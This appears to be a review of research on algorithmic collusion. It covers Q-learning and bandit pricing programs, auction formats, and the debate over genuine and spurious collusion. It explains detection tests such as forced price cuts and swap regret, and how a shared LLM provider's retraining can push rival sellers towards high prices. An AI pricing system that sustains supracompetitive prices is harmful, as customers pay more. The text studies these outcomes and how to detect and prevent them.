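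The set of allowed bids may matter more. Rawat's programs can bid in steps of 0.1 up to the full value of 1. If one program bids 1, the other earns nothing whatever it bids, so it has no reason to bid high. In a second-price auction, its low bid then sets the price. Banchio and Skrzypacz left out the bid of 1, so their second-price auction has only one competitive outcome. Rawat's programs also explored differently. They began with entirely random bids and made fewer random choices over the first 90 percent of a run of 100,000 auctions.

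Rawat's results also only partly support the case for disclosure. Among the Q-learners with a fixed value, first-price auctions earned about 0.03 less than second-price auctions with asynchronous updating and about 0.04 more with synchronous updating, which is the direction of change Banchio and Skrzypacz would predict. But revenue in both formats was lower with synchronous updating. In first-price auctions it fell by about 0.035 on average, whereas Banchio and Skrzypacz found a large increase.

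In both papers, more bidders raised revenue. Going from two bidders to four increased it by 21 percent of average revenue among the Q-learners with a fixed value and by 57 percent among the LinUCB bidders. The effect on the gap between formats is less clear. Rawat writes that extra bidders shrink the first-price disadvantage among Q-learners, but the coefficients imply the opposite. With a fixed value, first-price auctions earned about 0.06 more with two bidders and about 0.05 less with four.

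In the second row, first-price revenue was lower only at the end of the runs. Over all 100,000 auctions, including the learning phase, revenue did not differ significantly between the formats. A seller whose bidders keep replacing or retraining their programs might therefore lose no revenue by using first-price auctions.

A budget-pacing program scales all of an advertiser's bids down when it is spending the budget too fast and up when it is spending too slowly. Unlike the other methods, it doesn't search for the lowest bid that would win, so it isn't pulled towards bidding one step above its rival. This may be why, with pacing, first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its full bid, earned more than second-price auctions. Rawat measures the revenues without tracing their causes, but points out that pacing programs dominate the large advertising platforms. A platform that switched to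 second-price auctions because of the Q-learning results could therefore lose revenue.

### Low bids without a learning mistake

*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, by Bichler and co-authors, gives a different reason for low first-price revenue. An advertiser usually gives an agency a fixed budget and judges the agency by its return on investment, the profit divided by the amount spent. A bidder that maximises this return gains more from a low bid than one that maximises profit. If an item is worth 0.80, winning it at 0.53 gives a return of about 50 percent, while winning it at 0.41 gives about 95 percent. The bidder will accept losing more auctions for the higher return.

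For three bidders whose values are random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a reserve price r, the equilibrium bid of a return-maximiser with value v is

bid = v² / (2v − r).

With a reserve of 0.05, a bidder with a value of 0.80 bids 0.41, whereas a profit-maximiser would bid 0.53. In a second-price auction, both would bid 0.80, because bidding one's true value remains the best strategy. The formulas give an average revenue of about 0.39 in the first-price auction and 0.50 in the second-price auction. All these bids are competitive. The gap between the formats shrinks as more bidders join.

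Bichler and co-authors then tested whether learning programs would reach this equilibrium or bid even lower. Three bidders used epsilon-greedy, Exp3 or Thompson sampling for 10 million auctions and received only the results of their own bids. Each program kept separate estimates for each of the 21 values an item could have. In ten runs per setting, average revenue matched the equilibrium prediction and bids were close to equilibrium, including when the three bidders used different algorithms. This is consistent with the pricing simulations by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, in which the same three algorithms did not lead to clearly high prices.

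These results differ from those of Banchio and Skrzypacz, but the settings also differ. When values change from one auction to the next, a program can't learn to stay just above a rival's fixed bid, and two programs are less likely to settle into a tie. The conflict with Rawat is more direct, because Rawat's Thompson sampling bidders also had random values and maximised profit, yet they produced less revenue in first-price auctions. Rawat's runs were a hundred times shorter, and the programs fitted a single model across all signals instead of learning each value separately. Neither paper tests whether these differences explain the conflicting results.

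Bichler and co-authors do not conclude that collusion is unlikely in real advertising markets, where demand, budgets and the set of bidders keep changing. Some advertising exchanges reported lower revenue after they moved to first-price auctions, but bidders took time to adjust and demand changed over the same period. Exchanges also cannot observe what a slot is worth to each bidder, so they cannot tell from the bids alone how far below value those bids are. Announcing the lowest winning bid could help distinguish the explanations. It should raise bids if outdated estimates are holding them down, but bidders that already maximise their return on investment would have no reason to bid more.

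## Are these high prices collusion or a learning mistake?

When two sellers in the example market both charge 0.8, each earns 0.192. Their profits and the price customers pay are the same whether the sellers charge 0.8 because they fear retaliation or because they have not learned that a lower price earns more. Economists disagree about whether both cases are collusion, and *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* counts at least three different phenomena called collusion.

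### Genuine and spurious collusion

In *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues call high prices genuine collusion only if they rest on reward and punishment, so that programs keep prices high because undercutting would bring retaliation. They call the collusion spurious if the programs merely miss a chance to earn more. Chica and colleagues use the same terms and describe as spurious the lock-in they proved can occur when all starting values are zero.

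The 2023 article compares two ways of exploring. Two Q-learning programs sold identical goods, choosing among 15 prices. The goods cost 1 to supply, and customers would pay up to 2. In one version, all value estimates started above any possible profit, as in the simulations by Asker and colleagues, and the programs never chose prices at random. In the other, the estimates started at neutral values, and the programs chose every price at random at first, then did so less and less often.

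Memoryless programs with inflated starting values ended with prices well above cost. Those that explored at random almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest price on the grid above cost. The researchers then let the programs remember the last pair of prices. With inflated starting values, prices were high even when the programs gave almost no weight to future profit, so the threat of retaliation could not explain them. With random exploration, prices were competitive when the programs gave little weight to future profit and rose with that weight, until the sellers earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profits. The programs in these last markets punished forced price cuts, but memoryless or shortsighted programs did not.

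Calvano and colleagues conclude that spurious collusion seems to come from inflated starting values. That explanation fits Q-learners in their market but is too narrow to cover every case. The firms that Baek and colleagues studied tested prices at random and had no inflated estimates, yet still ended up charging more than the competitive price.

### Poor exploration

Other researchers suspect that many apparent cases of collusion come from poor exploration. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated programs that operate batteries in a power market and receive only past market prices and their own payoffs. The programs quickly reached decisions that Abada and Lambin call seemingly collusive, which they attribute to imperfect exploration rather than special sophistication. They suggest that a regulator could prevent these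 outcomes by requiring the programs to learn separately or by intervening while they learn.

*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) analyses two memoryless Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma. If the programs keep exploring at a constant rate, they do not end up cooperating. If exploration fades too quickly after both have come to rate cooperation above competition, they never learn to compete. In simulations where programs with one period of memory chose how much to produce, cooperation became less common as the final exploration rate rose from 0.1 to 10 percent. These programs were capable of punishing one another, so the researchers recommend ruling out insufficient exploration before looking for genuine collusion.

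*Less than meets the eye* (Lambin, 2024) challenges the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues in the same way. Each program first estimates the profit from each price while its rival is also experimenting. Those estimates can be far from what the same prices earn once both programs stop experimenting, and the programs correct them slowly.

In the example market, such estimates can trap both sellers. Suppose both programs first pick prices at random between 0.10 and 1.00, so each faces a rival price that averages 0.55. The best reply to that average is 0.45, which earns 0.182. When the experiments end, both programs charge 0.45, but against each other they earn only 0.155. Their estimates for 0.45 fall, and they move to neighbouring prices with higher estimates. If they have the same records and break ties the same way, they change prices together and again earn less than estimated at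 each price, until both charge 0.55. There each earns 0.173, which matches its estimate because its rival's price now equals the average from the experiments. A program that went back to 0.45 alone would earn 0.182, but neither does, because its estimate for 0.45 has already fallen below 0.173.

Lambin goes further and argues that the punishments in the 2020 experiment have the same origin as the high prices and do not cause them. Lambin reports that the memoryless version of that experiment also produces prices above the competitive level. The 2020 article had found only a slight gain without memory, most of it due to the coarse price grid. Differences in how the programs explored might reconcile the two findings. But the profit gain in the 2020 experiment also fell to 16 percent when the programs gave less weight to future profit. Threats explain this fall easily. If joint experimentation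 alone caused the high prices, the fall would have to come from the effect of the discount factor on learning itself.

### Is a profitable mistake still collusion?

Banchio and Mantegazza agree that their coupled Q-learners misjudge the value of defecting, but still argue that the result "is a form of collusion". They point out that an outsider could not tell the cycles from a cartel's price wars. Each program's behaviour also keeps the other's estimates wrong, so the errors persist. Because the mistake lasts and raises both firms' profits, it differs from a programming error that someone will soon notice.

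This argument is strongest if the aim is to protect customers, who pay the high price whatever causes it. It is weaker as a reason to hold firms liable, because it is easier to blame a firm for a threat than for not knowing its demand curve. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) reports that courts have read the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, as requiring an express agreement on prices. Neither programs that learn to punish on their own nor programs that learn badly meet that standard, so current US law does not distinguish between them. The distinction would matter under a future law that banned pricing algorithms from making threats.

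### Forcing a price cut

The usual test for threats is to force one program to cut its price and see whether its rivals punish the cut, as Calvano and colleagues did in 2020. But memoryless programs that are still learning can also appear to punish it. In the investment game, forcing Alice's program to defect would set off the same brief spell of joint defection as a random defection. An investigator can avoid this false positive by switching off learning before forcing the cut. A memoryless program with frozen estimates keeps charging the same price, so any reaction must come from a rule that uses past prices.

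Such a rule does not have to use the rival's prices. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, repeated the 2020 experiment with five possible prices and let each program remember only its own past price. Over 100 simulations, prices ended closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one. When Courthoud forced one program to undercut, its rival carried on as before because it had no record of the cut. The program that had undercut then punished itself by going even lower for a while and losing money before it returned to the high price.

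This can keep prices high because the programs rarely test two unusual prices in a row. Suppose a program in the example market follows any cut to 0.533 with one period at 0.10, then goes back to 0.8, while its rival stays at 0.8 throughout. The program earns 0.256 in the period of the cut and 0.087 in the next, for a total of 0.343, which is less than the 0.384 it would earn from two periods at 0.8. It therefore records the cut as unprofitable, although staying at 0.533 for both periods would have earned 0.512.

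This is better described as a learning mistake that takes the form of a punishment, because the rival does nothing and a seller that understood its own program could cut its price without any penalty. Courthoud considers it collusion under Harrington's definition, because a seller that leaves the high price is punished. Regulators could not rule out such schemes just by banning pricing algorithms from using rivals' past prices, since programs can learn them without that information.

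### Retraining one program

Courthoud's own test was to freeze one program and let the other explore and learn again from the beginning. The retrained program earned more than before whenever prices had been high. This happened both with programs that remembered only their own prices and with programs that remembered both sellers' prices and could punish a price cut. Retraining brought no gain when the frozen rival always charged the competitive price.

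A gain from retraining therefore shows that the rival's high price could be exploited, but not what had kept prices high. It also complicates the case for genuine collusion. In the 2020 experiment, a single forced price cut lost money in more than 95 percent of cases, which suggests that the threat of punishment was effective. If a retrained program can still find a more profitable strategy against a rival that punishes, the threat deters simple undercutting but not every deviation. Calvano and colleagues accept that their programs do not always make the best choice, but say the departures are small.

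Retraining a live pricing program costs its owner money, and the rivals' programs have to stop learning while it retrains. Courthoud therefore tried a version that uses only one firm's past data. It calculates the best strategy from the most recent profit and the situation that followed, for each combination of situation and price. The new strategy was more competitive when prices had been high, and no more profitable when the rival had been charging the competitive price. But the results were noisy, and for programs that remembered both prices, the new strategy did not raise profits significantly. A change in strategy was therefore easier to detect than an increase in profit.

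### Measuring regret

An investigator can also measure how much profit each seller passed up, without examining how the programs work. Chassang and Ortner proposed a definition of non-collusive behaviour of this kind in 2023, as did Hartline, Long and Zhang in 2024. As Arunachaleswaran and colleagues summarise it, a pricing algorithm behaves non-collusively if its swap regret per period shrinks to zero.

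Ordinary regret compares a seller's total profit with what the best single price would have earned over the whole history. Swap regret makes the comparison separately for each price p that the seller charged:

swap regret = Σ over p of [ max over p′ of Σ over periods at p of (π(p′, q) − π(p, q)) ],

where q is the rival's actual price in the period and π is the seller's profit.

Suppose a rival in the example market charges 0.20 in half of all periods and 0.80 in the rest. The seller charges 0.40 when the rival is at 0.20 and 0.60 when it is at 0.80, and earns 0.174 on average. The best single price, 0.433, would have earned only 0.169, so the seller has no ordinary regret. But both of its prices are too high. Replacing every 0.40 with 0.333 and every 0.60 with 0.533 would have earned the seller 0.004 more per period, so it does have swap regret.

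If both sellers in a two-seller market have vanishing swap regret, the average price must converge to the competitive level. Measuring swap regret also avoids the dispute over genuine and spurious collusion. If both sellers always charge 0.8, each has a regret of 0.064 per period, because it could have earned 0.256 instead of 0.192 by charging 0.533 against the same rival prices. Its regret is the same whether it was afraid to cut its price or did not know that a cut would raise its profit.

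Hansen and colleagues calculated something similar for their UCB sellers. At the two lowest noise levels, each seller earned about 81 percent of what it could have earned by responding optimally to its rival's prices, so it could have raised its profit by nearly a quarter. At the three highest noise levels, where prices were near the competitive level, sellers earned 95 or 96 percent of that maximum.

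An investigator measuring regret has to know what other prices would have earned, and the firm's own data can be misleading. UCB sellers that have settled on 0.8 seem to have chosen well, judging by their own records, and so do sellers that fit demand lines and have reached a resting price. An auditor who leaves out the rival's prices, as the firm did, will make the same error and find no regret. The audit therefore needs both firms' prices, and those prices must have varied independently enough to separate their effects.

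### High prices when only one seller has regret

The guarantee also requires every seller to pass. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study a market in which only one does. Two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to produce, and customers buy from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1. Under competition, the price would be close to zero. One seller, the learner, uses an algorithm with vanishing regret. The other, the optimizer, then chooses its strategy, knowing that the learner will adapt to it.

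The optimizer can do well by drawing its price from the same distribution in every period, regardless of what the learner does. Suppose the chance that its price is at least x is 0.37/x, for any x from 0.37 to 1. A learner that charges just under x then wins the customers with probability 0.37/x and earns about 0.37, whatever x is. A small adjustment to the distribution makes prices just under 1 slightly better than the rest, so the learner moves to those prices. It then makes a sale only when the optimizer charges 1, which happens 37 percent of the time. In the other 63 percent of periods the optimizer makes the sale, at an average price of 0.58, so it also earns about 0.37 per period. Customers pay 0.74 on average, or 2/e, the same fraction of the monopoly price that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically.

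"Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats" proves that both sellers earn at least a fixed share of monopoly revenue when the learner has vanishing regret and the optimizer does at least as well as it would by pricing at random. The proven share is below 0.74. If the learner also has vanishing swap regret, the optimizer can draw its prices from a fixed distribution under which neither seller would gain by switching to any other algorithm. The paper concludes that high prices require neither a threat nor a failure to optimize, contrary to Harrington and to Calvano and colleagues.

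The optimizer in this example would fail the regret test. Given the learner's actual prices, the optimizer could have earned almost 1 instead of 0.37 by charging just under them in every period. It does not do this because it anticipates that the learner would soon cut its price in response. This deters the optimizer much as a threat would, but the learner has no rule, written or learned, for the purpose of deterring undercutting. Any seller that learns from its results would react in the same way. The learner passes the test, although it profits from the high prices as much as the optimizer does. A regulator that checked only one firm, or certified one vendor's software, could therefore approve an algorithm and still find near-monopoly prices in the market.

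### Would firms fix the mistake?

A seller making this mistake passes up nearly a fifth of its possible profit, but correcting it may not pay for long. Suppose two sellers have charged 0.8 for 100 periods, and the rival chooses between 0.4 and 0.8 by picking the price with the higher average profit in its records. One seller corrects its estimate and cuts its price to 0.533. It gains 0.064 per period for 60 periods, until the rival's average for 0.8 falls below 0.144 and the rival switches to 0.4. After that, both charge 0.4, and the seller earns 0.048 less per period than it did before the cut. These losses cancel its gain after another 80 periods. If the rival were a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1, it would abandon 0.8 after only five periods, and the losses would cancel the seller's gain about seven periods later.

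A patient owner would keep a program that mistakenly misses the profitable price cut if they understood that a better program would eventually bring the rival's price down. Hansen and colleagues raise this possibility when they write that firms may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified". Genuine and spurious collusion then become hard to distinguish, because the high prices result from an error that the owners choose not to fix.

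Whether a firm gains by installing a better program depends on the rival it faces. Asker and colleagues found that a seller never does worse with the asynchronous program, while Wu and Zeevi found that modelling the rival is the better choice among sellers that never stop testing. Abada and colleagues let Q-learners compete with an actor-critic program built from two neural networks, and the actor-critic program consistently earned more. They conclude that a firm acting alone has no reason to choose the simpler Q-learner, so choosing it might be a sign of tacit collusion. According to the journal abstract of *Collusion by mistake*, more advanced algorithms may in some situations solve the problem instead of making it worse.

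Neither conclusion is reliable as a general rule. The 2023 article by Calvano and colleagues cites work by Frick in which actor-critic programs learned genuine collusion, and did so much faster than Q-learners. Firms also have ordinary reasons to use simple software. Hansen and colleagues cite an estimate that only 2.4 percent of sellers of best-selling products on Amazon used pricing algorithms that took competitors' prices into account. If ignoring rivals is that common, it is weak evidence of a firm's intentions. Intent would be much easier to infer if a firm had tested a better program and rejected it because prices fell.

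### When the rival runs the same rule

In all these arguments, the mistake concerns a price cut that one seller makes alone. Two copies of the same program may never make such a cut. Suppose two UCB sellers have identical records, in which a price of 0.4 has earned an average profit of 0.144. If one program switches to 0.4 in the next period, the other will too, because it has the same records and follows the same rule. Each will then earn 0.144, which matches its estimate. The estimate is wrong only if something outside the programs changes one seller's price. For example, if a manager overrode one program and set its price to 0.4, that seller would earn 0.24.

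Philosophers know this distinction from Newcomb's problem. A player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change their contents. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find the million. For the UCB sellers, the causal value of charging 0.4 is 0.24, the profit with the rival's price held at 0.8. The evidential value is 0.144, the expected profit given that the program has chosen 0.4.

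A program that averages its past profits records the evidential value of each choice. Oesterheld (2018) makes this point about agents in general in *Doing What Has Worked Well in the Past Leads to Evidential Decision Theory*. An agent that repeats whatever worked well records only what happened when it made each choice, including anything that tended to happen at the same time.

Learning programs don't necessarily cooperate with their copies. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose payoff depends on both the action they take and their policy, meaning their probabilities of choosing each action. It proves that a learner that estimates the value of each action can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if, given that the learner is following it, no other action would do better than the ones it uses.

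Two copies that draw their prices independently fit this description. Suppose each charges 0.8 with probability h. A seller then earns 0.192h on average when it draws 0.8, and 0.144 + 0.096h when it draws 0.4. The second amount is larger for every h, so the only ratifiable policy is always to charge 0.4. Yet both copies would earn the most if they always charged 0.8. Such learners therefore cannot settle on the best shared policy as long as they keep trying both prices and their estimates become accurate. This result does not apply to UCB sellers in lockstep, because their prices match in every period, not just on average.

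Independent exploration noise matters because it adds lone price cuts to the records. A joint cut to 0.4 earns 0.144 and a lone one earns 0.24, so a program's average for 0.4 rises with the share of its tests that it makes alone. When that share reaches about half, the average passes 0.192 and the program switches. If joint tests become rarer while random tests continue at a constant rate, the share rises towards 1 and the average approaches the causal value of 0.24.

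The evidential reading is a weaker defense of the sellers that fit demand lines. When the rival's price moves by half as much as the seller's on average during price tests, so that A is 0.5, the estimated slope is −0.6. This correctly predicts sales during the tests, but the true slope is −0.9 if one seller changes its price alone and −0.3 if both make the same change. The estimate is therefore wrong on either reading when both sellers move to the price their software recommends. It matches the true slope for a shared change only when A is 1 and the sellers' prices always move together.

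Coupled Q-learners are a mixed case. While both programs are defecting, each keeps an old estimate of the value of cooperating. That estimate is badly wrong for a random test of cooperation, because the other program would not match it. But it is nearly right for the return to cooperation, because both programs tend to return together.

### What data from petrol stations can show

Researchers rarely have access to the programs in field studies. In the best-known field study, Assad and colleagues found that margins at German petrol stations rose only where both local rivals adopted pricing software. This suggests that the increase depends on how the programs interact, since software that only estimated demand better should also have helped a station that adopted it alone.

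If prices rise more when both sellers use pricing algorithms, that does not show which kind of interaction is responsible. A threat works only if the rival can respond to it, and price tests can become correlated only if both sellers run them. Software that reacts to rivals' prices, as in Brown and MacKay's model, can also have a larger effect when both firms use it. Calvano and colleagues note that studies of this kind, including Musolff's work on Amazon, typically cannot identify the mechanism behind the high prices.

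Prices should be higher where demand is steady whether the cause is collusion or a learning mistake, so comparing markets with steady and unsteady demand would not tell the two apart either. Unsteady demand makes it harder for sellers to detect undercutting, which weakens threats, and it breaks up the correlated price tests of UCB sellers. A price war that ends with a return to high prices is also ambiguous, because coupled Q-learners go through similar cycles.

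The most informative events would be price cuts with a cause outside the local market, such as a national promotion by one chain. Petrol stations display their prices, so a rival's software could react directly. But a matching cut would not prove punishment, because a lower price is also the normal competitive response. If a seller in the example market cuts its price from 0.8 to 0.533, its rival's best reply is 0.444. Only a price below that would point to punishment, because the rival would be giving up profit in that period to charge it. To find the equivalent threshold for a real petrol station, a researcher would need good estimates of its costs and of how many drivers switch when prices change.

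## What happens when rival sellers use pricing agents from one provider?

Many of the high prices described so far arise only when rival sellers' programs resemble each other. UCB sellers that move in lockstep follow the same rule, and sellers whose price tests fade out, leaving them near the joint-monopoly price, use similar testing schedules. Firms that write their own software would match this closely only by luck, but competitors that rent a pricing agent from the same supplier, called a common provider, may match by default.

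The provider can link its clients' learning without telling one client what another charges. It can change their prices at the same times; give them the same rule, starting data or random numbers; leave the same facts out of every client's demand model; or retrain one model on all their results. Some of these effects have been proved, while others are only plausible.

### Prices that change on the same schedule

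Light and Wang take the correlation between sellers' price tests as given in their theorem, but they list reasons to expect it. Amazon limits how often a program may query and update prices through its seller interface, and it has announced annual and usage-based fees for outside developers. Developers therefore have a reason to send price changes in batches, which tend to start at regular clock times. A third-party repricing tool may also update prices for many clients in the same window. Even without a common provider, a market-wide change in demand can prompt many programs to start testing again, and promotions such as Black Friday move many prices at once.

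The best evidence on timing comes from Amazon. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff found that sellers who began using repricing tools cut their prices by 16.93 percent, and that market prices fell by 9.67 percent. Vendors of these tools responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to try to get competitors to follow. According to Light and Wang's summary of the evidence, the resets often happen at fixed times at night, when few customers are buying, and one repricer seems to have been overwhelmed by scheduled requests.

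Musolff's results support the claim about timing, since many sellers on Amazon change prices at the same times. But the results don't show that any seller misjudged its customers, because the software resets prices to try to draw rivals' prices up, rather than to learn about demand.

Prices can also change at the same time without being correlated. Suppose a provider updates two clients in the example market every hour, tossing a separate coin for each to choose between 0.35 and 0.45. The prices are uncorrelated, so both sellers estimate the correct slope of −0.9. If one coin toss instead sets both prices in half of the hours, A is 0.5 and the resting price rises from 0.4 to 0.533. The effect of correlation on price is proved and the shared timing is documented, but it is an inference that a provider's schedule makes real price tests rise and fall together.

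### The same rule, starting data and random numbers

Douglas and colleagues proved that two copies of a deterministic rule come to rank the high price first if they start without data and the market treats the sellers alike. A shared provider gives rival sellers the same rule. It may also give them the same starting data, for example by starting every new client with the estimates it learned from earlier clients.

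Real clients differ in costs, customers and luck, so their records soon differ too. The simulations with different exploration settings and staggered starts suggest that high prices can persist despite such differences, though far from always. A provider could accidentally undo the differences by releasing a new version that discards old records, because every client would then start again on the same day with the same data. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

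Starting out identical does not always help the copies. *The Symmetry Trap* studies games in which each player does better by choosing differently from the other. It proves that learners with the same starting point remain identical and settle at the symmetric Nash equilibrium, where they earn less than more varied learners could. Copies reach the joint-monopoly price only if each also evaluates a price by what it earned when the other copy charged the same price.

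Random exploration protects against this only if the copies draw different random numbers. Programs usually compute their "random" choices from a starting number called a seed, so two copies with the same seed make the same choices as long as their records match. Two sellers using Exp3 reach the competitive price when they draw separately, but with shared draws they always charge the same price, so both come to favour 0.8, as UCB sellers in lockstep do. Exp3's extra weight for rarely chosen prices doesn't prevent this, because it corrects for how rarely a price was tried, not for what the rival charged at the time.

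The copies do not have to share every random draw to keep prices high. Once two epsilon-greedy sellers both favour 0.8, the low price keeps looking worse than 0.8 as long as more than half of their tests of it happen at the same time. This argument extends the proof for deterministic rules to programs with a shared seed, but it is a calculation for a noise-free market, not a simulation or a finding about real software.

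### The same gap in every demand model

A provider that leaves rivals' prices out of one client's demand model probably leaves them out of all. This omission matters even if the clients' tests are independent. In the model of Baek and colleagues, sellers that stop testing end above the competitive price if they all started too low or all started too high. A provider makes such a shared starting error more likely if it applies one default to every client, such as opening tests at 10 percent below the current price. It also tends to give clients the same testing period, and in Wu and Zeevi's simulations, prices near the joint-monopoly level depend on similar testing schedules. The result about starting prices is a proven theorem, but its link to providers' defaults is an inference.

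Default settings could have a similar effect on Q-learners. In Conjeaud's simulations, two programs were less coupled when they explored at very different rates, and programs left on the same default settings will explore at the same rate.

Shared data can also lead firms to make similar errors about individual customers. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025) model firms that predict what each customer will pay. Firms that train on similar data, or build on the same pre-trained model, make correlated predictions, and consumers are worse off as the correlation rises. Firms may accept less accurate predictions to make them more correlated. This theoretical result concerns predictions and doesn't require firms to test prices.

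### Retraining one model on both sellers' results

Retraining on pooled results is the channel that only a common provider can create. Cao and Hu (2026), in *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, study two sellers that take price recommendations from one AI model. An earlier version of the paper was titled *LLM Collusion*.

In each round, the model favours either the high or the low price for both sellers. Its propensity θ is the probability that it favours the high price. Each seller's recommendation matches the favoured price with probability ρ, which Cao and Hu call output fidelity, independently of the other seller's. At ρ = 1 both sellers always receive the same recommendation, and at ρ = 0.5 each recommendation is a separate coin toss.

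The profits are the same as in Banchio and Mantegazza's investment game, with r in place of g. A seller that charges the high price earns 2r if its rival also charges the high price and r if its rival charges the low price. In either case, the seller would earn 2 − r more by charging the low price.

The provider periodically compares the average profit after high recommendations with the average after low ones, then raises or lowers θ accordingly. Let a be the probability that the rival charges the high price when the seller does, and b the probability that the rival charges it when the seller charges the low price. The two averages are

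high: r + ra,  low: 2 + rb,

so the high recommendation looks better when

a − b > (2 − r)/r.

The difference a − b is the same measure of co-movement as A in the demand-line model. When θ is one half, a = ρ² + (1 − ρ)² and b = 2ρ(1 − ρ), which makes the difference (2ρ − 1)². At any other θ the difference is smaller, because the model then leans the same way most of the time and an unusual recommendation is more likely to be a slip that affects only one seller. High recommendations can therefore look better at some θ only if (2ρ − 1)² exceeds (2 − r)/r. This gives the threshold

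ρ = ½ × (1 + √((2 − r)/r)).

| r | Threshold for ρ |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.95 |
| 1.2 | 0.91 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 |
| 1.8 | 0.67 |

Below the threshold, high recommendations look worse at every θ, and retraining drives θ to zero. Above the threshold, they look better in a middle range of θ. A model that starts below this range still ends at zero, while one that starts inside or above it settles at the upper edge. Both outcomes are then stable, and the starting propensity determines which one occurs. The same calculation for the two-price example market also gives a threshold of about 0.91.

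Suppose r is 1.5, ρ is 0.85 and θ starts at 0.5. A seller told to charge the high price faces a rival charging the high price 74.5 percent of the time, while a seller told to charge the low price faces one 25.5 percent of the time. High recommendations therefore earn an average of 1.5 × 1.745, or 2.62, and low ones earn 2 + 1.5 × 0.255, or 2.38. Retraining raises θ until it settles at about 0.85, where both kinds of recommendation earn 2.74. Both sellers then charge the high price in 61 percent of rounds, and they charge different prices in about a quarter. If θ had started below 0.15, it would have fallen to zero. If ρ had been 0.75, high recommendations would have earned 2.44 at the start and low ones 2.56, and prices would have become competitive wherever θ started.

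When each retraining uses little data, chance can move the model from one outcome to the other. Cao and Hu simulated the case just described 20 times at each of four retraining intervals. The model reached the high-price outcome in 15 percent of runs when the provider retrained after every round, 70 percent when it retrained every four rounds, 95 percent at every 16 and 100 percent at every 64. They conclude that infrequent retraining raises the risk of high prices.

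### How far the retraining model applies

The result depends on what the provider compares. Its data contain both sellers' prices, so it could compare high and low recommendations while holding the rival's price fixed. The low price would then do better by 2 − r every time, and θ would fall to zero even at high fidelity. Cao and Hu's provider corrects for how often it gave each recommendation but not for the rival's price, so its comparison has another form of omitted-variable bias.

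A provider that instead trained its model to raise its clients' total profit would push θ towards 1 even below the threshold. Average profit per seller in this model is 2 + 2(r − 1) × (share of high recommendations), which rises with that share at every level of fidelity. The threshold therefore applies only to a provider that judges each client's results separately and ignores the rival's price.

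Cao and Hu also assume that the provider sees the prices sellers set and how profitable those prices were. As evidence, they cite consumer chatbots that train on users' conversations by default. Business access can work differently. For example, the queries in the best-known language-model pricing experiment were excluded from training. A specialist pricing service fits the assumption better, because it has to record clients' sales to do its job.

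The shared lean is harder to justify for a language model. If two sellers send the same text, the model gives each possible answer the same probability for both but draws their answers separately, so its recommendations would vary independently from round to round. Their advice would move together only if something common to both sellers varied, such as market news, the random seed or the product they sell. With many products, the model might lean towards high prices for some and low prices for others, and retraining across products would then pick up the correlation.

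Sellers also do not always follow the recommendations. If each seller in the worked case replaced more than about 18 percent of its recommendations with a coin toss, effective fidelity would fall below the threshold. Hovenkamp's *algorithmic price fixing* notes that hotels using a shared pricing tool were free to ignore its recommendations but followed them most of the time, and could let an "autopilot" upload them directly. *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants, in groups of three sellers, took non-binding recommendations into account when they set prices. One algorithm recommended a collusive strategy with mild punishments but lowered market prices. Another recommended a strategy that was an equilibrium of the repeated game, and led to a wider range of outcomes, including more collusive ones.

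The theorem also doesn't give a time frame. With the step sizes in Cao and Hu's simulation and no noise, ten retrainings raise θ from 0.5 to only about 0.71. They assume six to twelve months between major retrainings, so this would take five to ten years. The step size can be chosen freely in their model, so θ could rise faster or slower with a real provider. Cao and Hu leave open what happens with more than two sellers, or when the pricing model receives each seller's own history.

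According to the abstract of the revised paper, using several providers, adding noise to recommendations or following them less often all push the market towards competition. If two models' leans were unrelated, a − b would be zero, so low recommendations would always look better. But Cao and Hu doubt that switching providers would remove the correlation completely, because developers train on overlapping text and often train smaller models to imitate leading ones.

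### What a provider could do to keep prices competitive

A common provider is also well placed to prevent these mistakes because it already has every client's prices, which a seller working alone may be unable to collect. Adding those prices to each client's demand model removes the omitted-variable bias, provided that the model also covers important rivals that use other software and the tests are not perfectly synchronised.

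Randomising each client's tests separately removes the bias, even without using rivals' prices. In the example market, with tests of 0.05 above and below the usual price, testing independently instead of always together costs each seller only about 1 percent of its competitive profit.

A provider could also implement synchronous updating more easily than a single seller could, because the provider can estimate demand from all its clients' data. Synchronous updating leads to competitive prices when programs ignore future profit, and it would also prevent Q-learners from becoming coupled.

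### Does the provider have a reason to do it?

A provider that charges for its software must consider what each client would earn without it. Suppose both sellers in the example market use an agent that charges 0.8. A seller that dropped the agent and charged 0.533 would earn 0.256 instead of 0.192 for as long as its rival stayed at 0.8. If it knew this, it would pay nothing for an agent that kept it at 0.8. If the two sellers decided together whether to adopt the agent, they would compare 0.192 with the 0.144 each earns under competition, and each would pay up to 0.048 per period.

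Harrington (2024) turns this distinction into a test for lawsuits that accuse a software developer and its clients of an unlawful agreement. The adopters' average price rises with the number of adopters if firms coordinate their decisions to adopt the developer's pricing algorithm, but does not depend on that number if each firm decides independently.

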